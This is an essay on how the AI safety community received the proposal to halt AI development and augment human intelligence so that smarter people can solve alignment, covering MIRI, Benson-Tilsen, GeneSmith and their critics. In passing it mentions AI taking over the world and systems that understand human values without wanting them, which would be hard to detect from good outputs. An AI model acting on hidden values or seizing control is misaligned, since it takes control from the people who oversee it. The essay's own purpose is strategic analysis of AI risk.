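# How the AI safety community received the proposal to survive AI by making humans smarter

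## The proposal and the community that received it

Human intelligence augmentation means raising people's intelligence by biological or technical means. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, propose it as a way to survive the arrival of machines smarter than any person. They think today's scientists are unlikely to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers or humanity intend. So they want governments to stop the development of more powerful AI while biologists and engineers make some people far more intelligent, so that those people could work on alignment.

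The best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that turned to alignment around 2003, long before it was an established field. They have argued for the proposal since about 2022 and presented it to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Other writers call making humans smarter "amplification" or "enhancement", or use the abbreviations IA and HIA. Older texts say "Friendly AI" where people now say "aligned AI".

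### Halt, augment, align

The plan begins with an enforced international halt to the development of more powerful general AI. Strong augmentation follows, meaning enough to produce many people at or beyond the level of today's best scientists. Those people then work on alignment, and humanity builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) only once they have solved it.

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they think augmentation should come before the alignment work. They do not think the problem is unsolvable. Their main concern is that human researchers' judgement is not good enough for their confidence in a solution to be strong evidence that it works. They compare the field to alchemy, whose practitioners were sure they were close to making gold and were reliably wrong. Scientists can usually recover from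 this kind of error because they see that a theory has failed and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the first serious mistake with superintelligence would kill everyone, so researchers have to know that a design works before they run it.

They think a few people have come near to that kind of knowledge. Einstein reached general relativity by reasoning from slight evidence, decades before satellite clocks showed its effects directly. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they are rationalising, and might stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't. The proposal depends heavily on this claim, which is more about calibration than raw problem-solving. If very intelligent people are no better than others at knowing when they are wrong, augmentation would speed up their work but leave them with the same blind spot.

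Yudkowsky also wrote on Twitter that he no longer believed civilization as it stands would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because its academic bureaucracy cannot tell real alignment research from bogus research. He and Soares would not hand the job to AI systems either, since they expect any system able to do it to be dangerous already. Modestly augmented humans, by contrast, would keep the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else.

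The halt has to come before augmentation because AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive work) might arrive before augmented people could do the necessary research. MIRI (2024) reported in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it had polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023 on when AGI would arrive. The median answer was 9 years and the mean 14.6. A child conceived that autumn, with whatever genetic advantages parents could then obtain, would be about eight at the median date. Augmenting adults would be quicker, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not think it would make a halt unnecessary. They write that even people well past Einstein's level probably could not solve alignment and then build a safe superintelligence under the pressure of an arms race. They have in mind many augmented researchers working for years or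 decades.

Augmentation depends on the halt, but the two men present the halt as worth having even if no one is ever augmented. They invite people who dislike augmentation to join them in demanding a halt and to argue about the rest later. They are also less sure of augmentation than their critics sometimes suppose. On the If Anyone Builds It page, they say it is very uncertain whether such a plan would work, and they present it as one of several options that deserve investment.

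### The routes to smarter people

Four technologies recur in the discussion, and they differ most in whom they would change.

Reprogenetics covers the genetic and reproductive techniques that let parents choose or change the genomes of their future children. In the simplest version, embryo selection, a couple using in vitro fertilisation has several embryos sequenced and picks one partly by a score that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait. More ambitious versions would repeat the selection over several generations of cells in a laboratory, or edit the embryo's genome directly. Because all of these techniques act only on future children, any gain would reach alignment research about two decades later, when the children have grown up and learned the subject.

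Gene editing in adult brains would try to make similar changes in people already alive, by delivering editing molecules to large numbers of neurons. Trained researchers could then benefit without the wait. But the molecules are difficult to deliver, many edits would be needed because thousands of variants each influence intelligence slightly, and many of those variants probably act while the brain is developing. In the comments on MIRI's 2024 update, one person who favoured editing estimated that known variants would already allow a gain of about 30 IQ points in embryos, and probably much less in adults. Another thought editing could not raise anyone above the normal range within decades.

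Brain interfaces connect a living adult's brain to a computer, through implanted electrodes or through sensors and stimulators outside the skull. Existing devices mostly restore lost abilities, such as moving a cursor or producing speech. Proponents hope that faster communication between brain and machine, or between brains, will someday increase a healthy person's abilities.

Brain emulation, or uploading, means scanning an existing person's brain and running a detailed copy of it on a computer, rather than changing anyone's body. The operators could in principle run the copy faster than a biological brain, duplicate it many times and then improve it. If this worked, it would produce a team of experts without waiting for a new generation to grow up. No one can yet scan or simulate a human brain in enough detail to do this.

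### How MIRI came round to it

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Studying the question convinced him that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI moved to alignment. By then he had considered a career in augmentation and decided against it, mainly because he did not expect sufficiently powerful techniques to arrive before AI did.

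Yudkowsky (2008) set out his reasons in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. His main analogy was that someone who wants a large flying machine will find it easier to build a 747 from scratch than to enlarge a bird, because the bird was never designed to be altered. He thought brain emulation would need so much computing power and knowledge of how brains work that somebody would probably have built AI along the way. He also feared that biology would be slow, that regulators would forbid the experiments, and that a mind pushed far outside its natural design might go mad.

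Still, he did not reject augmentation. He declined to claim with any confidence that Friendly AI was easier or safer, and said he might switch jobs if a better technique turned up. He objected to leaving Friendly AI alone while others worked on human brains, because that strategy would fail catastrophically if augmentation took longer than AI. Halting AI development might have removed that objection, but in the same chapter he judged that halting a technology tends to require unanimity that nobody can get.

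Wei Dai, an independent thinker whose posts on decision theory and AI were well known among MIRI's followers, took the other side. In *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011) he proposed a plan close to the present one. It would invest in cloning or embryo selection to raise the number of geniuses (von Neumann's level, or an IQ of 180 and above) and try to delay all significant AI work until those children were adult researchers. He listed drugs, neurosurgery and brain emulation as alternatives. He argued that there must be some level of intelligence below which the chance of building a Friendly AI is negligible, and that humans seem just barely smart enough to build an unfriendly one. It would be a surprising coincidence if the two levels were the same, and if the friendly one is higher, unenhanced researchers who try are likely to fail, or to help produce an unfriendly AI by accident.

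One commenter replied that people build things with knowledge as well as intelligence, and that knowledge accumulates, so a species that can make windmills may eventually make space shuttles. Dai answered that only the next hundred years mattered for the choice, because if AGI were more than a century away, emulation or augmentation would probably arrive first without any special push. His threshold argument is strong within that period, but as he said himself, it rests on an intuition about where the thresholds lie, and nobody has since found a way to measure them.

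MIRI's leadership considered the idea more formally in 2013, when Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, devoted the September instalment of his series *AI Risk and Opportunity* to what he called the IA route. He was doubtful about it. He thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could solve Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and were not racing against the easier task of building unfriendly AI. If they failed, he expected the cause to be a lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he was not confident that either improves predictably with IQ above about 140. He also worried that powerful augmentation would spread through the economy and speed up AI along with everything else. He said that colleagues, including Yudkowsky, disagreed with some of this.

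Muehlhauser's doubt about rationality bears directly on Yudkowsky and Soares's current case, because they want augmented researchers above all to be able to tell when an idea is wrong. Neither side had much data. Muehlhauser called his thoughts quickly sketched, and the psychology he cited on how IQ differs from rational thinking concerned ordinary people, not anyone near the level the proposal calls for.

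Technical failure influenced MIRI more than these exchanges did. At the end of 2020, Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In 2023, the public and policymakers took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Both developments led to MIRI's strategy update of January 2024, which put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI thought the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough. Its main policy aim was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood far more. It thought even this was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

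The update mentions augmentation only in two footnotes. One concerns how a halt could end. MIRI would regard it as a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, but regulators may struggle to recognise when building it has become safe. Soares therefore suggested that researchers give up on designing AGI from scratch and pursue brain emulation or cognitive enhancement, where the risks are far lower and success is much easier to recognise. According to the other footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky think that people of present-day ability should not work on technical alignment, but should put the effort into making humans smarter and leave alignment to those smarter successors. The footnote's example is uploading, whereas the book's website, a year or more later, focuses mainly on biotechnology.

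According to the same note, people at MIRI have different levels of hope about technical research, and Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, argued in another footnote that MIRI should keep a substantial focus on such research. Augmentation was thus the conviction of the two most prominent people there, not an institutional programme. It was also a reversal. Dai commented that he had argued for augmentation in 2011 and on other occasions, when MIRI was confident it could solve AI and alignment quickly, and he suspected it was overconfident again, now about the difficulty. When he reopened the subject in late 2025, a commenter who had spent about a decade around MIRI's researchers agreed that augmentation now looked like a much better bet than the work people had once preferred, but pointed out that Yudkowsky had never claimed to be certain.

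### Whose reception, and how anyone can know it

In 2011 Dai defined "we" as the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the readers of LessWrong (the discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009), and other people who expected a technological singularity. The community is now much larger. It includes alignment researchers at AI companies, universities and nonprofits, strategists who write about how governments and companies should handle AGI, and the foundations and donors who pay for much of the work. Many of them have never considered themselves followers of MIRI, and some already disagreed with it when they joined the field.

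No survey of alignment researchers seems to have asked what they think of augmentation. MIRI polled its staff on when AGI would come, but its update reports only two people's beliefs about augmentation. The closest thing to a count is from 2011, when Justin Shovelain told Dai that most of the two dozen people he had shown a draft paper to agreed, or nearly agreed, with its argument that augmentation should come before AI. He had chosen the readers himself, and they read the draft years before large language models existed.

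The remaining evidence is what people wrote and what they funded. Posts and comment threads are good evidence of the arguments but poor evidence of how many people hold them. Commenters are the people who cared enough to reply, mostly on a site whose founder is the proposal's leading advocate, so the threads probably exaggerate how seriously the wider field takes augmentation, in both support and opposition. A researcher at an AI company who finds the idea irrelevant has little reason to say so in public. Reviews of the book come from a wider group, though a reviewer may spend only a paragraph on augmentation and the rest on whether superintelligence would kill everyone. Grants and new organisations are harder to fake, since someone gave up money or a career for them. But they reflect the judgement of only a few donors and founders, and a donor may fund research on intelligence for reasons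 unrelated to AI.

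## Supporters who hold it to be the main way out

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has made the fullest case for augmentation from outside MIRI's leadership. He is a mathematician who worked at MIRI for seven years on how to keep AI from destroying humanity. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), he concluded that he was not smart enough to solve the problem, and he doubts that anyone alive is. He now promotes reprogenetics through the Berkeley Genomics Project, which he co-founded.

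He briefly explained his reasoning in an appeal for donations on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects. He ultimately wants to lower existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. Much like Yudkowsky and Soares, he reasons that alignment is probably far too difficult for the current generation, so AGI has to wait for smarter people. The only method of strong augmentation that he expects both to work and to be feasible soon is engineering the genomes of future children. In *New cause area*, a post addressed to the effective altruism movement, Benson-Tilsen (2026) calls a pause in AI the top priority but adds that "in the long run, you still need an out".

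### More brainpower, better odds

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen writes that surviving the creation of AGI will probably require solving philosophical problems that the present population cannot solve in the time it has, which he estimates at some decades. He therefore wants there to be many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above the average. This corresponds to an IQ of 205, which no test can measure because there is nobody to calibrate it on. He estimates that about one person in a trillion reaches this level, so there is roughly a one in a hundred chance that even one is alive today. He calls strong amplification "the only way forward for humanity", though in a later *FAQ* on AI timelines he describes it as among the best ways to reduce the risk.

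His evidence that the problem is beyond people today is mostly that he and his colleagues tried and failed. Their failure carries some weight because MIRI started early, but MIRI may have chosen an unproductive approach, or the field may have been too small. Seven standard deviations is also a guess about what would be enough. One commenter thought a single person of that ability would probably do. Another answered that one person could still do only one thing at a time, and might not want to work on alignment at all.

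Benson-Tilsen said that alignment is probably extremely difficult and that more brainpower would give humanity a better chance, though maybe not a high one. He wrote this in the comments on *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), his guide for scientists seeking money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

After he began working on augmentation, several people asked him whether it would backfire by producing more smart people to build dangerous AI. He replied in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), arguing mainly that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. Likewise, he thinks it is much easier to make an AI that wreaks havoc than one that benefits people. Developers can also learn by trial and error, because a failed attempt to build AGI kills nobody. Alignment researchers can't,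 if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the first serious mistake would be fatal, so he expects extra brainpower to help them more than it helps developers.

The rest of his case depends heavily on this asymmetry, which is most convincing if today's researchers can already build a dangerous AGI, as Wei Dai suspected in 2011. Smarter people might then build one sooner, but they would also make an aligned one possible for the first time. If building AGI instead still requires ideas as difficult as those alignment requires, smarter people would supply both, and the dangerous system could still come first. Benson-Tilsen can't easily dismiss this possibility, because he argues against being confident that AGI will arrive within fifteen years.

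He also expects smarter people to slow AI development or make it less attractive. The usual reasons for building AGI are cures for diseases, new technology and material abundance. If millions of geniuses were already providing these, companies would have less reason to risk building AGI and a harder time justifying it to the public. A richer society could also spend more on monitoring AI research and working out treaties. But there will not be millions of geniuses until parents have used reprogenetics widely for a generation or more, so only a halt could restrain AI companies while the first augmented children were growing up.

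Benson-Tilsen thinks smarter leaders at AI companies might help too. Most of them do not want everyone to die, and he expects people with a better grasp of consequences would notice sooner that they were building something lethal. He grants that clever people can talk themselves into convenient beliefs, but he thinks this is harder when a danger feels concrete, and that understanding a danger makes it feel concrete. For example, people recoil from a needle used on someone with HIV because they know how the virus spreads, even though they cannot see it.

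In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but all three companies went on building more powerful systems. Benson-Tilsen could reply that they thought extinction was a risk, not a near-certainty. In that case, smarter leaders would stop only if AGI is as lethal as he believes and they come to agree with him.

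He makes a similar point about ordinary researchers, who can now dismiss critics as people who do not understand the technology. They would find it harder to keep up their morale if many people who were clearly more able told them to stop.

He admits that some of the new geniuses would work on AI anyway, but argues that if society steers its ablest people towards AGI, that is a hard problem that needs more brainpower to solve. This may be true in the long run, but the same people could speed up AI before society's incentives changed. He also doubts the sincerity of some who raise the objection, since few of them are trying to repair the society they describe. Their sincerity has no bearing on whether they are right. He later wrote a sequel on the ways augmentation might do harm.

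### The reversal test

The shortest argument in the essay starts from the claims that making humanity, or many people, less smart would not decrease existential risk, and that the current level of intelligence is not very likely to be the best one for reducing it. Benson-Tilsen concludes that increasing intelligence would probably decrease the risk, though he says this is not a proof. The method comes from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who devised it to expose bias towards the status quo. Under this method, people who think that both more and less of something would be bad should explain why the present amount is right.

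The argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one in its last line. The first answer means that at every lower level of human intelligence, existential risk would be at least as high as it is today. The second means that today's level is not the one with the lowest risk. Together they imply that some higher level is safer than today's, but not that every higher level is, or that the next step up is. Risk might rise with the first 20 IQ points, as more people became able to do AI research, and fall only once some people could solve alignment. The conclusion follows in general only if risk keeps falling as intelligence rises, which critics of augmentation dispute.

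The first answer is doubtful too, at least if AI is the main threat. A somewhat less intelligent humanity might have invented AGI centuries later, or never. Dai's threshold argument supports this: people slightly less intelligent than today's could not build an unfriendly AI and would be safer from it, though perhaps worse at handling plagues or wars. Lowering people's intelligence now would help less, because the chips and methods already exist, but it would probably still slow AI down.

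Anyone who accepts Dai's argument should therefore hesitate over the first line of the reversal test. They can still support augmentation, because on Dai's view humanity is stuck between his two thresholds and nobody proposes going back down. This argument is better than the reversal test, but it depends much more on the size of the increase. A modest gain might only add to the number of people who can build dangerous AI, so the plan would need either very large gains or a firm halt to AI development while people made smaller ones.

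Benson-Tilsen concentrates on large gains for a practical reason. In a *FAQ* on weak amplification, he argues that the hard part is having good reason to think a method raises general intelligence at all, and that anyone who has such a method can probably develop it into a strong one. He still says weak methods "would be fantastic."

### Raising a few people or raising everyone

The reversal test concerns the intelligence of humanity, or of many people, while the plan to solve alignment depends on a much smaller number of extraordinarily intelligent people. Benson-Tilsen wants both widespread gains in intelligence and these exceptional people, but some of his arguments apply to only one of these goals.

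His hope that society will restrain AI developers depends on broad access to augmentation. He says that most people do not want anyone to build AGI, and that strong moral majorities usually regulate the people who defy them. He says augmentation would make the majority better at this if it were widely available, and he writes the "if" in capitals. If only a small group could use an empowering technology, that group might escape regulation or drift away from everyone else's morals.

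One reader of *New cause area* pointed to the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that works to reduce lead poisoning, and claimed that it raises IQ for less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this would be a fantastic intervention, but said humanity would benefit most from "specifically more very very smart people", because it is short of good ideas. He added that the same lead can be removed only once. Another reader thought the world was shorter of people able to carry out existing ideas, which would call for raising average IQ. Benson-Tilsen supposed that it was short of both.

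Removing lead would help many people but barely raise the top of the intelligence range, so it would do little for alignment if the problem is beyond everyone alive. Reprogenetics might eventually raise both the average and the top if millions of parents chose it, but the first cohort would be small and would probably come from families who could afford the procedure. The plan relies on that cohort or the next one to solve alignment, and neither would have the protection that Benson-Tilsen expects from wide access.

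He also insists that nobody should pressure parents into having such children for humanity's sake, because he thinks that would lead back to eugenics. The plan therefore depends on the free choices of parents and, later, of the children, who may prefer to study something else.

### Why reprogenetics comes first

Supporters of augmentation have to explain why evolution did not already make people smarter. Benson-Tilsen discusses this as Algernon's law, named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. If evolution could easily have made a change to the brain and did not, the change probably did nothing for reproduction or harmed it. He therefore expects little from drugs, brain training or better sleep. But he thinks there are ways around the law, because biologists can select for intelligence more strongly than evolution did, and people can now tolerate drawbacks that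 their ancestors could not, such as a brain that burns more energy.

He divides the methods into two groups. In one, scientists work out how the brain produces intelligence and then engineer improvements. In the other, they copy what nature has already done. Billions of people carry different combinations of genetic variants, and researchers can record which variants go with higher IQ scores without knowing what each one does. In his guide for grant applicants, he says he prefers reprogenetics, which belongs to the second group, because he thinks it is quite likely to work and because parents have a strong reason to want it apart from AI, which is to lower their children's risk of disease.

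The *Overview* estimates how much reprogenetics might achieve. Existing polygenic scores, the kind used in embryo selection, explain more than 12% of the variation in IQ. The square root of 0.12 is about 0.35, so raising an embryo's score by ten standard deviations should raise its expected IQ by at least a third as much, which is 3.3 standard deviations or 50 points. Raising the score that far would take repeated selection or extensive editing in the laboratory, far more than choosing among one couple's embryos. The IQ gain is also less than half of the seven standard deviations he is aiming for, so the rest would have to come from exceptional parents, better scores or luck.

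Benson-Tilsen regards the main unsolved problem as epigenetic. Cells carry chemical marks that control which genes are active, and a cell grown and altered in a dish usually lacks the pattern an embryo needs to develop healthily.

He considers the other routes weaker or more dangerous. Even optimistically, he expects gene editing in adults to add at most two or three standard deviations, because of problems with delivery and brain development. Nobody knows how to write software for a brain interface that would improve a person's philosophical reasoning. He has more hope for connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, but he estimates that a major effect would need more than a million connections. Current implants offer fewer than ten thousand, and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record.

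He likes brain emulation least, although MIRI's 2024 update gave it as an example of what people should work on. He thinks that a partial success could be a major advance towards AGI, and that an emulation would not be limited by the size of a skull. Researchers would also have to fill gaps in the copy by trial and error, which might produce a humanlike mind with alien values.

A commenter in the 2023 thread *What does LessWrong/EA think of human intelligence* ranked the routes similarly. They thought a few hundred edits to a single cell could produce someone smarter than anyone who has ever lived, whereas editing an adult would mean altering billions of cells. They also estimated that Neuralink's implants had about a hundred thousandth of the bandwidth needed to network human brains usefully.

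Benson-Tilsen concedes that his preferred route has serious disadvantages besides the long wait for children to grow up. The children cannot consent, and the route is the most politically contentious and the hardest to improve by trial and error. Researchers might learn within months whether a treatment for adults works, but they would wait about twenty years to learn whether a genetically selected child had become an unusually good scientist. That leaves time for only one or two rounds of correction in the decades he thinks are available.

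### From adult editing to "superbabies"

GeneSmith and kman, who write under pseudonyms on LessWrong, came to augmentation from genetics. GeneSmith is a software developer who runs a startup working on making many gene edits at once. In *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023), they proposed editing the brains of living adults, because progress in AI had made GeneSmith doubt there was time to wait for enhanced children to grow up. The plan was to "make alignment researchers smarter, then kindly ask those researchers to solve alignment".

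Like the commenter on MIRI's 2024 update, they put the gain from known variants in an embryo at about 30 IQ points. For adults, they assumed that half of the intended edits would succeed in an average brain cell and that a variant would have half its usual effect. They also assumed that editors could reach 90% of the variants, that 98% of those would be safe to target, and that accidental damage would cancel 5% of the benefit. Together these assumptions leave 21% of the gain, or about six points. They thought that better genetic data could plausibly bring the gain above 100 points. Geneticists dispute such projections. James Lee of the University of Minnesota, quoted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Could CRISPR gene editing design babies with superior intelligence?* (2016), pointed out that researchers had no reliable way to tell which variants cause the differences.

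Readers raised the familiar problems with gene editing in adults. One, who managed a cell-therapy laboratory, thought delivery was the hard part. A later reviewer cited brain development and did not believe editing could make adults substantially smarter, but still thought the post was important.

GeneSmith was also cautious, giving the project a 10% chance of having something ready for human testing within five years. When asked, in effect, whether it mattered more than alignment work, GeneSmith said no, because the most likely way to solve alignment was still for a lot of smart people to work on it directly. GeneSmith saw augmentation at the time as a way to help current researchers and did not suggest that they stop their work.

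By *How to Make Superbabies* (2025), GeneSmith and kman had turned to embryos. They estimated that 500 edits could raise a child's IQ about 50 points above the parents' average, compared with 12 points from choosing the best of 500 embryos. GeneSmith thought AI was more than 50% likely to take over the world before the first such children grew up, but still supported the project, arguing that humanity had no backup plan if alignment failed. GeneSmith also thought it was "kind of nuts" that augmentation was not the primary plan.

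Their case doesn't require governments to agree to a halt. GeneSmith guessed that gene editing would become the most important technology in the world in perhaps 10 to 20% of futures, those in which AGI takes a long time or a war or an AI disaster delays superintelligence. GeneSmith thought even those odds justified the spending, since significant progress would cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with billions for AI. The 10 to 20% is a personal guess, made when the company was about to seek $8 million from investors, and the conclusion depends on it as much as on the genetics.

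### How much independent support there is

Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* was well received on LessWrong. The site's editors featured it, calling augmentation one of the most important things to think about this century. One reviewer still guessed that augmentation was the best way for humanity to reach "a glorious destiny", though a little less enthusiastically than before. Another reasoned that people who feel stuck on AI should give more attention to intelligence. A third reader had gone in the opposite direction from Benson-Tilsen, leaving augmentation research after several years to work on alignment, because there did not seem to be enough time for a new generation.

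These supporters did not all reach their views independently. The first reason Benson-Tilsen gives in *HIA and X-risk part 1* is that Yudkowsky, whom he calls the best thinker on strategy for reducing AGI risk, recommends augmentation. He adds that almost everyone else whose judgement he somewhat trusts on the subject seems to be in favour, but he names none of them. The website of If Anyone Builds It in turn recommends Benson-Tilsen's work as further reading.

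A commenter on *How to Make Superbabies* complained that people were deferring to Yudkowsky on genetic enhancement although he had explained little of his reasoning. The commenter also could not name a single major strategic success of Yudkowsky's. The complaint about reasoning applies less to Benson-Tilsen, who has published his reasoning at length and asked for counterarguments. But his agreement with Yudkowsky that present-day researchers will fail is weaker evidence than the same view from someone who had reached it outside MIRI.

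## Critics who say it gives up on today's researchers too soon

The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated MIRI's growing pessimism that humanity would solve alignment in time. Several people who share MIRI's fear of AI thought it had given up on today's researchers too early. They reject the inference that because hardly anyone has made progress, people without augmentation can't solve alignment, though few of them say that the problem is nearly solved or that the field is in good shape. If they are right, the world may still need a halt, but researchers could use the time to work on alignment themselves instead of waiting for augmented successors.

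### Ten or twenty attempts

One reader made the fullest version of this objection in a comment on MIRI's January 2024 strategy update. The commenter thought that unenhanced researchers might solve technical alignment, or at least clear up much of the confusion around it, within ten years and perhaps much sooner. They guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach, and that many of those people had similar assumptions about what the problem is. If those assumptions are wrong, their failures are far from independent.

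The commenter suspected that the shared premises came partly from Yudkowsky. Many people in the field learned to think about AI from the Sequences, his long series of essays on rationality. The commenter ranked the Sequences among the greatest philosophical texts of the century so far, but thought they got some key commitments wrong. The commenter also worried that MIRI took its own framework for granted and then concluded that further effort was doomed. Readers can't check the claim about wrong commitments, because the commenter did not name them, saying it would take too long to explain.

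MIRI's history gives the complaint some support. The institute worked on the mathematical theory of idealised reasoners from 2013, then on a programme with more engineering from 2017 to 2020. It did not try to expand its theory team in 2021 and 2022, and the team did not grow. Other efforts were small too. One LessWrong writer guessed that twenty years of spending on technical and governance work in AI safety came to less than one year's budget at CERN, the particle physics laboratory (about €1.2 billion). The writer would have felt very good about the field's progress if it had no deadline.

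MIRI largely agrees with the commenter that very few people have tried the hard part. In the update, MIRI described the field as mostly working on topics away from the core difficulties, or assuming those difficulties away. It also thought that any breakthrough would probably come from an unexpected direction, which sounds much like the commenter's plea for people with different starting points. The commenter thinks nobody has properly tried the hard part yet, while Soares does not expect enough people to try it before it is too late.

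### Physics around 1905

The commenter argued from the history of science that a stuck field can move quickly, and so can look hopeless shortly before it succeeds. In the late nineteenth century, physicists were so attached to the idea of absolute rest that they spent decades searching for the ether, the medium they thought light travelled through. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the main ideas of special relativity but never took the last step, even after Einstein published the theory in 1905. The commenter's other examples were Newton's year of discoveries in mathematics and physics, and Darwin's *Origin of Species*. They wrote that, from outside, this kind of work looks like one person doing something odd until a clear explanation lets everyone else see the point.

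Yudkowsky and Soares cite Einstein too, and the critics can point out that he succeeded without augmentation. The pair would reply that a mistake would only have embarrassed him.

The commenter chose examples from fields that did break through. The alchemists in Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison also had the wrong concepts, and they kept them for centuries. Newton spent years on alchemy without success. Breakthroughs can also be slower than they look. Darwin had the idea of natural selection about twenty years before he published it. Physicists could also test their ideas, and they learned that something was wrong when they repeatedly failed to detect the ether, but alignment researchers may get no such warning.

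On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity can face problems that even the best human scientists can't solve, or can't solve in time. This is true, but it doesn't establish whether alignment is one of those problems. The history of science is a reason to doubt confident predictions of failure, but it can't be used to estimate the odds of success.

The commenter's ten-year timetable for a breakthrough is about the same as the median of nine years that MIRI's researchers gave for the arrival of AGI, so without a halt the breakthrough might come just too late. With a halt, it could come well before the first genetically enhanced children were old enough to do research.

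### Training people first

Another commenter on the update asked why nobody had seriously tried training. They pointed out that people commonly spend three or four years on a bachelor's degree and two more on a master's, and suggested the field might set up a talent programme of similar length "before throwing up our hands". In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a much shorter usual path for newcomers, in which a computer science graduate joins a short training programme or wins a small grant, then spends a few months on a problem.

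Wentworth imagines two such newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. After a few months she understands why this is hard, correctly sees that she has made no progress, and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a human can judge between them. He gets some toy results and feels that he is making progress, so he stays, although Wentworth thinks he has not addressed any problem likely to decide the outcome. After this has happened enough times, most people in the field are like Bob.

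If Wentworth is right, just adding newcomers will not produce many more attempts on the hard part. But his story is also a fairly good argument for the longer programme, because Alice left at a point when a graduate student in mathematics would still have several years of funding and a supervisor telling her that being stuck is normal. It would be hard to find supervisors who could tell whether a student was stuck on the right problem.

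MIRI tried something similar from about 2006 to 2012, when it put most of its effort into building communities concerned with existential risk and general problem-solving ability, including the rationality community around LessWrong. Many of the field's early members came from these communities, and alignment remained unsolved. But the communities had no six-year curriculum and few researchers to learn from, so their record is weak evidence of what a serious programme might do. Three successive groups could complete a six-year programme in eighteen years, slightly less time than a child conceived today would need to grow up and start research. The two approaches could also be pursued together.

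Not everyone close to Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that alignment should be left to smarter successors. One person, while explaining why the two men had stopped doing research, still thought that trying to solve alignment directly was the most useful thing the world could do, and hoped that hundreds of people would try hundreds of angles, after which much of the field could move to whatever looked promising.

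### The charge of overconfidence

Wei Dai raised a more general objection in the same discussion. He had not read everything MIRI had written about the difficulty of alignment, but what he had read did not persuade him that anyone could be so certain about it so far in advance. He had also written down specific doubts that he said nobody had addressed. He therefore suspected that MIRI had swung from one kind of overconfidence to another.

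Dai put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about one half, and the chance of doom if alignment succeeds at about one half as well. He counted losing most of the future's potential value as doom, along with extinction. Together these figures imply about a 75% chance of doom, which he thought more than enough to justify a pause. He also has a reason to favour augmentation that does not depend on giving up on today's researchers. He thinks humans have safety problems of their own, such as being easily persuaded of strange beliefs, and that humanity may have to become much wiser before it can be trusted with the powers aligned AI would bring.

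So Dai's criticism does not defeat the case for either the halt or augmentation. It is a stronger objection to the advice that people of present-day ability should not work on technical alignment. A government can reasonably halt AI if there is an even chance that researchers will fail, but researchers need to be much surer of failure before they stop trying, because the work takes few resources compared with what is at stake. This does not hold if the work does harm, for instance by giving AI companies false reassurance.

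Yudkowsky and Soares are very confident that today's researchers will fail. But if human judgement on this subject is as unreliable as they say, their own confidence is also poor evidence that no solution is within reach. They could answer that too much pessimism causes delay, while too much optimism could kill everyone. That is a good reason to halt, but it does not make the pessimistic estimate more accurate.

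Some critics go further and point to Yudkowsky's forecasts. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* complained that he had expected a small group to write a program that would improve itself into AGI, mocked approaches based on neural networks, and played down the importance of computing power. The commenter thought the roboticist Hans Moravec had better predicted when AGI would arrive. They also recalled MIRI's old thought experiments about wishes, such as the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a powerful servant follows instructions with disastrous results. They thought language models had turned out to be helpful genies that were surprisingly easy to make.

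Yudkowsky's mistakes about how people would build AI count against his intuitions, on which the case for despair largely depends, but they are not mistakes about how hard it is to align a superintelligence. The helpfulness of language models is more direct evidence about that. Seth Herd, in *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, agrees that early alignment thinkers expected it to be very hard to explain human values to an AGI, and that language models seem to understand those values rather well. He leaves open whether this is a reason to expect alignment to be easy. A system can understand what people want without wanting it too, and it is hard to tell from good outputs whether it does.

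Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, replied to Dai that Soares had never flatly called alignment extremely difficult. He quoted Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), which describes alignment as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, as humanity has done many times. Soares writes that it might be somewhat harder than physics because intelligence is complicated, or somewhat easier because people can look inside a working mind more readily than they can examine fundamental physical fields. Unusually, people would have to master general intelligence before they had spent much time working with it, because Soares expects an accident to kill everyone within a few years of the first AGI. He loses hope because nobody seems to be working on the hard parts and most people will probably not see the need until too late, rather than because of this order of events.

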